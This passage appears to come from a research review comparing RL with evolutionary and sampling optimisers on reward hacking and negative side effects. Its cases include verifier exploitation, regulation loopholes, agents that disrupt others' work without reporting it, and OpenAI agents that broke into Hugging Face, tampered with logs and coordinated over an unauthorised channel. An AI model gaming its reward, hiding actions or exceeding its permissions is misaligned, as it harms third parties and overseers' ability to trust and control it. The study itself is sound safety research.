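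The same tests would be much more informative if a developer ran them on one model before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and at several points during RL, with the same harness and prompts each time. The developer would need to record separately how often each version found a shortcut and how often it took one, because RL also makes agents better at searching. Training a second copy with RL in environments without known loopholes would show whether any increase in cheating came from RL in general or from rewarding hacks. Only the developers have the intermediate versions of the commercial models in these benchmarks.

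## Comparisons of different optimisers on the same objective

Researchers can test what RL itself contributes to reward hacking by giving several optimisers the same proxy and starting point and seeing which of them hack the proxy. Few studies do this, and they vary in how well they equalise the amount of search across optimisers.

### Best-of-n and RL against one reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI optimised language models against the same reward models in two ways, best-of-n sampling and RL. Human judgements of quality would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* reward model, as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses with preferences, then trained smaller proxy reward models,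 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels.

Best-of-n and RL both started from the same GPT-3 models, which had been fine-tuned on human demonstrations with supervised learning but not trained with RL. The RL method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, so best-of-n over-optimised the same kind of proxy that RL did.

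The researchers fitted a curve to each method. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold scores, measured from a starting value of zero, were approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With a larger $\beta$, the gold score starts to fall sooner. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for RL. Best-of-n has lost all of its gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. RL loses all of its gain at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak, so its decline is more gradual on this scale.

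Nobody needs to measure the divergence for best-of-n, because it depends only on $n$. Comparing the density of the winner's percentile, $nu^{n-1}$, with the uniform density for an ordinary response shows that the bound Wahi cites is exact if there are no ties:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, where the KL divergence from the initial policy is about 5.9 nats. They then tested it on up to 60,000 samples, where the divergence is about 10 nats. Because they chose the curve before the larger test, it is better supported as a prediction than most curves fitted to finished experiments.

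### Which method over-optimises sooner

Best-of-n over-optimises at a much lower KL divergence than RL. It also improves at a lower divergence, because RL uses much more divergence to get the same effect. Training can, for example, change a model's phrasing in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

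RL and best-of-n look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. At first, RL had a lower gold score for the same proxy score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. On this measure, neither method is clearly more prone to over-optimisation.

In practice, RL can still do more damage because it can move the model further from the original. Its divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the number of samples per prompt. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion samples per prompt to reach a divergence of 20.

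The quality of the proxy mattered a lot. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model being optimised made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

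As in the best-of-n experiment with Pythia, the "true" reward here is only another model's score, and the proxies share that model's architecture.

Later work suggests that the shape of the RL curve isn't peculiar to RL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports that, in experiments with DPO, the same logarithmic formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The formula may describe what happens when any method fits a model's weights to limited preference data. Correcting for summary length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

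*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It finds that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ passes a level set by $\ln M$, more optimisation brings no further gain. Extending that level is expensive, because doubling $\ln M$ means squaring the number of comparisons. The formula fitted both best-of-n and *policy tilting*, which reweights a model's responses towards those with higher scores. It levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so the two studies agree better about the existence of a limit than about what happens beyond it.

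### When the check is pass or fail

Reward models give graded scores, but many checks only accept or reject. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models against a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. The RL method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now very common for language models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, an *advantage* of

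$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

It then raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those in the others, with a limit on the size of each change. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

Over 20 rounds of training, the verifier's acceptance rate on test problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred in all five runs, each of which sampled only 320 responses.

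Best-of-n would have behaved differently with this verifier. A pass-or-fail check doesn't rank the responses it accepts, so best-of-n would have chosen among them at random. Before training, about 44% of accepted answers were correct (30.5 of every 69.5). If that proportion held for every prompt, best-of-n would have raised accuracy to about 44% but no further, however many samples it drew.

With the same model and proxy, best-of-n selection would have helped, whereas RL did serious harm. This is probably because RL carries what it learns from one prompt to the next. If the wrong answers that pass share a simple pattern, each update that rewards the pattern makes it more likely on all prompts, while correct answers have less in common. Best-of-n selects among answers to each prompt separately, so nothing carries over. The comparison is a calculation rather than an experiment, but it is a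 fairly clear counterexample to the idea that every optimiser hacks a given proxy to the same extent.

### Four searches for loopholes in regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared RL with three alternatives on 72 simulated systems of rules. For 32 of these, they took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed its loopholes. The model saw the rules and how outcomes would be scored, then wrote a plan to score well, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second language model worked out which actions the plan involved, simulated them and calculated the score.

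After each round, the researchers turned any loophole the model had exploited into a new rule and added it to the prompt. RL updated the model's weights with a variant of GRPO. Iterative prompting used the same growing list of rules but kept the weights fixed, and an evolutionary method had a language model mutate and recombine the plans. Best-of-n generated all its plans under the original rules. Each method could generate the same number of plans. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

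| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | The same inventions in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| RL | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that updating the weights beats searching without updates holds for the real regulations, where RL also had the highest share of plans that matched a known loophole. On the invented regulations, evolutionary search did about as well as RL, and in the fictional worlds RL came third. The last two columns contain the same loopholes in different settings, yet best-of-n's result changes by 16 points between them. With that much variation, RL's 7.5-point lead in the first column is weak evidence that RL does better in general.

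The comparison is also not entirely even. Best-of-n was not given the new rules, so nothing steered it away from loopholes it had already found. The evolutionary plans were often less practical, averaging 1.9 out of 4 for feasibility on the real regulations, compared with 2.8 for RL.

RL did have an advantage that the other methods can't easily match, because some of what the model learned about exploiting one set of rules carried over to another. When tested on the invented regulations, the best version of a model trained only on the real ones found over 15 percentage points more loopholes than a model trained directly on those invented regulations. Best-of-n has no comparable way to become better at hacking.

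### Molecules that satisfy the model

Drug designers often use search programs to look for molecules that a learned model predicts will act on a particular protein. The prediction is the proxy, and the true goal is a molecule that works and that someone can make. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues applied three optimisers to such predictions in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019). The first was a genetic algorithm that mutated and recombined molecular structures. The second was a neural network that wrote molecules as text strings and repeatedly trained on its own best output. The third was a particle swarm, in which many points move through a space of encoded molecules and share information about where scores are high.

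None of these is a policy-gradient method. The neural network's procedure is close to expert iteration, though, which McKee-Reid and colleagues classify as RL.

The researchers split the data for each of three proteins in half and trained a classifier on one half to guide the search. They also trained two control classifiers that the search never used, one on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the other half. If a molecule were really active, all three classifiers should tend to score it highly. As the searches went on, the guiding score kept rising, but the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell.

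Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result but questioned whether it shows three different optimisers exploiting the quirks of one classifier. They set aside a tenth of the data and found that the classifiers already disagreed about molecules that no optimiser had produced. For one protein, the held-out molecules with the highest scores got 0.5 to 0.6 from the guiding classifier but less than 0.2 from the control classifier trained on the other half of the data. That dataset had only 842 molecules, 40 of them active, so classifiers trained on different halves of it could be expected to disagree.

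Langevin and colleagues calculated what control scores to expect from the classifiers' disagreement alone, and the searches' control scores did not fall below that range. They then set up two tasks on which the classifiers agreed about ordinary molecules, and the gap almost disappeared for all three optimisers. However, they had also changed the starting population to one that resembled the training data, so better classifiers may not fully explain the smaller gap.

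They argue convincingly that much of the gap is regressional Goodhart, which would have appeared without any unusual exploit. But this doesn't rule out reward hacking. Even when the control classifiers agreed, the neural network produced molecules with long chains of sulphur atoms and other features that no chemist would want. The controls had been trained on similar data and shared the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that a molecule is any good.

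Other work compares genetic algorithms with RL more directly, but mostly by the scores they reach. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (2023) reports that two genetic algorithms scored 0.661 and 0.688 on one task, while REINVENT, an established RL method, scored 0.635. A higher score could reflect better molecules or more hacking. *A reproducibility study of "Augmenting Genetic Algorithms with Deep Neural Networks"* (2021) reports that the genetic algorithm it examined had beaten most earlier scores mainly by exploiting flaws in the scoring function. Its top-scoring molecules included long molecules with sulphur chains that are not feasible to make.

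RL can reach the same sort of exploit with fewer evaluations. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, and they tend to overrate large, greasy molecules that stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) used docking alone as the objective to show how easy it is to exploit. Saturn, an RL system, needed 10,000 evaluations to reach about the same best scores as a genetic algorithm and several other methods that had used 400,000. Saturn's top molecules had these faults. This was a single run, and the other methods' scores came from earlier work, so the comparison shows that RL can find a docking exploit quickly, but not how many of the genetic algorithm's molecules were any better.

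### An evolution strategy that did not hack

The most direct comparison of evolution and RL on a language model is in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* by Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used a slope-estimating evolution strategy (ES) to fine-tune all the parameters of models with billions of parameters, which many researchers had thought impractical. On an arithmetic puzzle, each round used only 30 noisy copies of the model.

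"Evolution Strategies at Scale: LLM Fine-Tuning Beyond Reinforcement Learning" compares ES and GRPO by using each to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions. The reward depended only on how concise the answer was, not on whether it was correct. In some GRPO runs, the model learned to output a few meaningless symbols, which were shorter than any real answer. This happened when the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0 or 0.01, but not at higher values. It didn't happen in any ES run, even though ES had no KL penalty.

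| Method | KL penalty $\beta$ | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None seen |
| ES, noise 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None seen |
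| ES, noise 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None seen |

Each setting had four runs of 1,000 rounds, but Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of the averages. The first two rows therefore describe only the GRPO runs that did not hack. The similar rewards do not show that ES optimised as strongly as the GRPO runs that hacked, which may have reached higher rewards. The omission may also explain why the divergence is lower with no penalty than with a penalty of 0.0167, when a penalty should reduce it.

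Four runs per setting is also very few. The table covers eight ES runs, and if ES hacked in 30% of runs, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no hacking in eight. The experiment tests one 7-billion-parameter model on one task with one obvious exploit. Most of the team work at Cognizant AI Lab, which develops ES and distributes software for it. The result may still be right, but it doesn't justify the paper's statement that ES is "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking. In their conference poster, Qiu and colleagues claim a "less tendency" to it, which is closer to what they found.

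The hacking result seems to have no published replication or rebuttal so far. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also fine-tunes language models with ES and GRPO, but it mainly examines how the two methods can reach similar accuracy while changing the model differently. The experiment also leaves open whether ES causes other harm, such as making a model forget earlier skills.

### Why averaging might protect against some hacks

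Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES resists hacking because it rewards a whole neighbourhood of models. It doesn't maximise the score $F(\theta)$ of one set of parameters. It maximises the average score of noisy copies,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is its size. If a hack stops working when the parameters change slightly, most of the copies around it will score badly. They admit that they have no direct evidence for this explanation.

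Suppose honest behaviour scores 0.7 across a wide region of parameters, while a hack elsewhere scores 1 inside a band and 0 outside it. A method that compares single points will prefer the hack, since 1 is higher than 0.7. ES, with noise of standard deviation 1, instead compares average scores over the parameters sampled around each point.

If the band extends 0.5 on either side of its centre, 38% of the copies around the centre land inside it, so the hack averages 0.38, which is less than honest behaviour averages. If the band extends 2 on either side, 95% land inside, so the hack averages 0.95, which is more. The two averages are equal when the band extends about 1.04 on either side. ES would therefore resist narrow hacks but not broad ones, and reducing the noise would make it vulnerable to narrower ones.

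Real models have billions of parameters, which could make it harder for hacks to win. If a hack tolerates changes of up to 2 in each of eight independent directions, about 69% of copies ($0.954^8$) stay within that range, and the hack narrowly loses to honest behaviour. Each further direction in which the hack is sensitive lowers its average score. But a narrow hack can still win if its score is high enough. The hack whose band extends 0.5 either side would beat honest behaviour if it scored more than about 1.83.

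Averaging over parameter changes penalises a fragile correct skill as much as a fragile hack. Many hacks are also robust. A model that always returns an empty list, or always answers with one symbol, might keep doing so through quite large changes to its parameters. An evolution strategy found the Q*bert exploits, so ES is not immune to reward hacking.

Another possible explanation, which Qiu and colleagues also mention, is that the two methods explore differently. GRPO explores by choosing tokens at random. A useless symbol with a probability of one in 1,000 at each step of a 100-token answer would turn up in about 10% of answers, and GRPO could reinforce it as soon as it earned a reward. In the ES experiments, each noisy copy of the model always chose its most probable token, so a rare symbol would appear only if the noise made it the most probable.

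If this is the reason, the protection comes partly from how the copies produced text and might disappear if they sampled at random, as GRPO does. Varying the noise could help distinguish this explanation from averaging. If averaging prevents hacking, hacks should appear once the noise is small enough. Qiu and colleagues varied the noise by a factor of three and reported no hacking at any level, but that range may be too narrow to settle the question.

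### What a KL penalty can block

In the ES experiment, a modest KL penalty seemed to stop GRPO from hacking. Other researchers had much less success with it. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had about the same effect as stopping RL early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. For the same divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without improving the gold score, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. When Liu and colleagues tried a KL penalty on three of their real regulations, the model found nearly as many loopholes as without it.

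Part of the difference may be how unusual the hack was to begin with. Suppose that a hack earns $g$ more reward than honest work and that the original model would produce it with probability $p$. Moving all the probability onto the hack creates a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the move pays only if

$$g > \beta \ln\frac{1}{p}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > e^{-g/\beta}.$$

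With $\beta = 0.01$, the hack's gain of 0.1 outweighs the penalty if the original model would produce the hack in more than about one in 22,000 responses. With $\beta = 0.0464$, the threshold rises to one in nine. GRPO applies its penalty token by token, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest why a small increase in $\beta$ could rule out strings of meaningless symbols.

A plausible plan for avoiding an airline's fees is much harder to block with the penalty, because the original model might well have written it. The penalty is weaker still against exploitation of the faulty verifier. Before RL began, 39% of the model's responses were wrong answers that passed the verifier, so moving entirely to such answers could incur a penalty of as little as $0.94\beta$. Making the penalty large enough to prevent that would also prevent most useful learning.

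## Evidence on negative side effects

Researchers have reported far fewer negative side effects than reward hacks from evolutionary algorithms, but most of their experiments contained nothing to damage, as Lehman noted in 2019. A typical evolutionary robotics task puts a simulated wheeled robot in a walled space containing only the objects the task needs, such as a light switch or tokens to collect. Lehman wrote that side effects in such a world are often "impossible by definition". When researchers move an evolved controller to a real robot, they usually match the surroundings to the bare simulation and supervise the trial closely.

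The lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence that evolutionary algorithms avoid side effects. To test for them, researchers have to include something valuable that the search could damage, leave it out of the score, and check afterwards whether it is intact.

### Test environments in reinforcement learning

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles on a grid, one of which tests RL agents for negative side effects. In it, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent could push it back. The reward depends only on reaching the goal and on the number of steps. A separate score, which the agent never receives, subtracts points for trapping the box. Two standard deep RL agents learned the short route.

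Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley presented SafeLife in 2019. It has larger levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells live, die and move by simple rules. Because the cells change by themselves, comparing a level before and after the agent acts would attribute too many changes to the agent. SafeLife instead compares the final cells with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. Agents trained with PPO did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

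Evolution seems to have no established test like these. The nearest evidence comes from searches that happened to act on something valuable.

### Skills lost under an evolution strategy

GenProg edited software that people used, and some of its patches closed a security hole by removing a working function. If a patch did close the hole, the lost function was a side effect rather than reward hacking.

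Fine-tuning can also destroy skills that a language model already had, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The fine-tuning reward usually measures only one of the model's many skills. Since January 2026, researchers have disagreed about forgetting in models trained with Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy (ES), which avoided a reward hack that sometimes occurred with GRPO.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 examples of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With ES, the model's Countdown performance had nearly levelled off after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The comparison covers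 only one model, one training task and one test of old skills.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, with 200 examples and 100 ES rounds for each. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. The pattern reversed on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where accuracy rose from 79.7% to 81.9% with ES and fell to 78.4% with GRPO.

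The same study explains why ES might damage skills that have nothing to do with the task. In a direction of parameter space that does not affect the score, nothing guides the search, and each update is a random step. With step size $\alpha$, $d$ parameters, $n$ noisy copies and $T$ rounds, the expected squared distance from the starting point is about

$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{n}.$$

The experiment used $\alpha = 0.00075$ and 30 copies. For 4 billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0 for ES, and 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO. Nearly all of the movement under ES was therefore random drift. Such drift can harm old skills even if they don't compete with the new one for resources, so this mechanism differs from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

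However, a model can drift far without forgetting much. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks. ES moved the models more than 40 times as far as GRPO did. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with one attempt per question.

| Model | Trained task, ES | Trained task, GRPO | Average of five other tasks, ES | Average of five other tasks, GRPO |
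|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | +2.9 | +7.8 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +3.9 | +7.0 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.9 |

ES caused almost no forgetting here, but the models also learned much less than they did with GRPO. The largest model got slightly worse at the task it was trained on, so its result barely tests whether ES can add a skill without removing others.

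Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier finding to overfitting on a small training set. This is plausible, since both studies that found losses used 200 examples per task, while GSM8K has about 7,500. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and length of training, so an experiment that varied only the number of examples would be more convincing.

They also found that GRPO usually made a model less likely to get at least one answer right when it had 16 or 32 attempts at each question, a problem that does not show up in single attempts. With both 16 and 32 attempts, GRPO scored below the original model in 15 of 18 comparisons. It had concentrated the models on fewer ways of answering, while ES slightly improved these scores on average. Each method can therefore damage something its reward omits, and which looks safer depends on what the researchers measure.

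### Farm animals bred for yield

Livestock breeding follows the same cycle as a genetic algorithm, with people choosing the parents, and has a much longer history. In 1998, Wendy Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications on broiler chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. They concluded that animals selected for high production were at greater risk of metabolic, reproductive and health problems. They attributed this to limited resources, since an animal that puts more of them into milk or muscle has less for everything else. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of proxies that omit goods competing for the same resources.

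Later work supports the concern. Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed 51,000 British broiler chickens in 2008 and found that, at an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. A 2010 review by Pascal Oltenacu and Donald Broom linked selection for milk yield to lameness, udder infections and reduced fertility in dairy cows. Feed, housing and management changed over the same decades, so breeding did not cause all the harm.

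Breeders can predict such effects with an extension of the breeder's equation. If they select on trait $X$, the change per generation in another trait $Y$ is

$$CR_Y = i\,h_X h_Y\,r_A\,\sigma_Y .$$

Here $i$ is how far the parents exceed the average on $X$, in standard deviations, $h_X$ and $h_Y$ are the square roots of the heritabilities of $X$ and $Y$, $r_A$ is the genetic correlation between the traits, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$.

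Suppose that breeders keep the 10% of animals with the highest yield, which gives a selection intensity $i$ of about 1.75. Suppose also that yield has a heritability of 0.3, disease resistance has a heritability of 0.1, and the genetic correlation between them is −0.4. Resistance then falls by about 0.12 standard deviations per generation. If 5% of animals had too little resistance to stay healthy at the start, about 6% would after one generation, which a farmer would probably not notice. After ten generations at the same rate, about 33% would.

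Breeders can remedy a side effect while still selecting for yield by adding the neglected trait to the score, as Norwegian cattle breeders did with udder infections in 1978. But someone has to notice the harm and measure it first.

### Unrequested damage by language-model agents

Most measurements of side effects in language models come from agents with access to files, programs or accounts. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks that conflict with something already in progress. An agent using GPT-5.5 had to start a training job on a graphics processor that another program was using. It shut that program down, started the job and reported only that training was running. An agent using Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for a client and didn't mention the cancellation. Both agents did what the user wanted but disrupted someone else's work.

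In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents complete a task but also cause harm. They started with 200 ordinary programming tasks, each with a correctness test. A language model slightly reworded each task and wrote a second test for a particular kind of damage. The reworded instructions did not ask for that damage. If a trial agent passed the first test but caused the damage, the reworded task became a candidate. Otherwise the model tried again, up to five times.

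One task was to write a script that appended a second file to a first and renumbered the lines, without adding the same text twice if it ran again. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the second file after copying it. The first file was correct, but the user no longer had the second file's contents as a separate file.

The final benchmark has the 150 candidates that language-model judges rated highest. Four stronger agents that were not used to build it completed 95.1% of the tasks on average. They completed the task but caused the damage in 58.2% of all runs, and completed it without the damage in 37.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of completion without the damage, at 44.7%.

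These rates do not estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary work, because every task had already led a weaker agent to cause damage. Some tasks are also questionable, since people who checked 25 of them accepted only 84% as realistic requests with a correct test for an unintended harm. However, each task tests for only one kind of damage and checks only the final state, so an agent could do other harm without affecting its score.

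*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found a much lower rate, with collateral damage in 15.2% of 2,211 runs across 11 models and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. It defines collateral damage as changes to shared data that the user did not authorise, and its tasks contain traps such as an ambiguous target. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios designed to draw out unauthorised actions, found such actions in 19.5% of harmless tasks. In one task, agents asked only to migrate a database also exposed the passwords or keys of a live system.

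A small change in a scenario's wording can affect the results as much as the choice of test. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never exceeded its task with the statement, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios without it. On the underlying models that the researchers compared across agents, removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. The researchers think agents follow the written limits instead of working out what the user would accept. A benchmark that spells out the limits could therefore miss side effects that an agent would cause when the limits are not stated.

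Like the benchmarks of cheating, these tests include only models trained with RL, so they cannot show whether agents trained without it would cause side effects.

### Side effects and plain errors

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates unintended behaviour from failures of ability in agents that operate computers. It counts harm as unintended behaviour if it comes from coordinated, goal-directed action that departs from what the user wanted. Deleting a colleague's files to make room for the agent's own would count, but deleting them by mistyping a path would not. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that they can recognise only by combining two harmless-looking facts. An agent that causes such harm may have ignored the hazard or failed to recognise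 it.

Checking whether the task succeeded helps distinguish side effects from ordinary failure, but not conclusively. The rates in *Task Success Is Not Enough* imply that damage was more common in failed runs than in successful ones. At least some of the damage therefore accompanied ordinary failure, so the 12.8% is the better measure of side effects.

User reports mix side effects with failed tasks even more. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classified roughly 550 reported incidents with coding assistants and found data loss in 31.1%. In one case, an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that did not work. This was a failed task rather than a side effect, because nothing the assistant attempted had succeeded. The 18 incidents in which assistants damaged existing features while pursuing another objective are closer to GenProg's deletions. People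 report incidents because something went wrong, so these reports can't be used to calculate a rate per task.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) describes a stranger failure in two small commercial models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model attempted each of several simple control tasks ten times, with 100 steps per run. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100 while both changed at random. At each step, it saw the rewards and penalties for each quantity separately.

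The models often did this well for dozens of steps and then began to increase one quantity without limit. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini added ever larger amounts to the second quantity and ended 10,978 above the target. It added 325 in the second-to-last step, which brought a reward of 325 and, by the task's formula, a penalty of nearly 110,000. Both models had almost no trouble with the single-quantity version.

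In another task, the models could add up to 10 units per step to two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one total from the eleventh step on and finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. The last ten units gained it about 0.9, while the penalty for imbalance was 460.

The models made errors that resembled runaway optimisation, neglecting one objective to maximise another. The neglected objective was part of the score, so this was not a negative side effect, although it looks like one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that it was not reward hacking either, because the desired behaviour would have earned the highest reward.

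They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models began to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, which the input listed, instead of responding to the current state. If so, text prediction alone could cause the problem, and a base model might have it too. They did not test this, and both models had been trained on human preferences. The study presents selected examples rather than failure rates, so it does not show how common the problem is. It also does not show whether current models still have it.

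### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

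Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 700 agents took part in the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

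On either account of the motive, the agents were trying to raise their score by illegitimate means, and they harmed a company that had no part in the test. This was an attempt at reward hacking that, like a negative side effect, harmed something the score did not count. It was not strictly a negative side effect, because the agents were not achieving the intended goal of solving the test's problems. The two failures can therefore occur together, and an agent's search for more control over its score can cause the outside harm.

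The investigation is much weaker evidence that such harm arises outside RL. OpenAI's agents were trained with RL, and the investigation examined what they did and why, not how they would have behaved with different training.

### Remedies tried outside reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested impact penalties mostly in RL. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised SafeLife agents for actions that changed how well they could pursue an unrelated, randomly generated goal. The agents still did their tasks and caused fewer side effects. Lehman suggested that penalties for changing the environment could be adapted for evolutionary algorithms, but did not test the idea.

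Some evolutionary systems already limit change in a simpler way. After GenProg finds a patch that passes, it removes any edits the patch doesn't need to pass. This prevents accidental damage from surplus edits, but if the patch passes only because it deletes a feature, the deletion stays. In the ES experiments, Ba and colleagues reversed more than three quarters of the parameter changes after training, starting with the smallest, and accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same. A developer could therefore undo many of the changes with little loss of accuracy on that task, but the large changes that remain might be the harmful ones.

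The evidence for stopping early is stronger. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, 300 rounds of ES per task caused sharp losses on tasks the model had learned earlier, while 100 rounds largely avoided them. Accuracy on the newly learned task was 1 to 4 percentage points lower with 100 rounds than with 300 for three of the tasks, and 8 points lower for chemistry. The shorter training did not prevent the fall in general knowledge. Abdi and colleagues' results also favour stopping early, since the later rounds damaged old skills without improving the new one.

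People can apply their own judgement in an evolutionary search by choosing which candidates reproduce. They might reject a robot that breaks vases even if nobody had thought to include vases in the fitness function. Lehman considers this promising for avoiding side effects. But people get tired of judging candidates, so large searches would need many participants or a learned model of their choices, which would be another proxy for what people want.

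A person can approve a language-model agent's actions as it works, which requires no further training. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes about 7,500 runs of Qu and colleagues' benchmark across four agent products. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took unrequested actions substantially less often than the other three, which allow more actions without asking. The products differ in other ways, so the approval step may not account for the whole gap. Approval also protects only against damage that the person recognises. For example, someone who approves "free up the graphics processor" may not know that a colleague's program is running on it.
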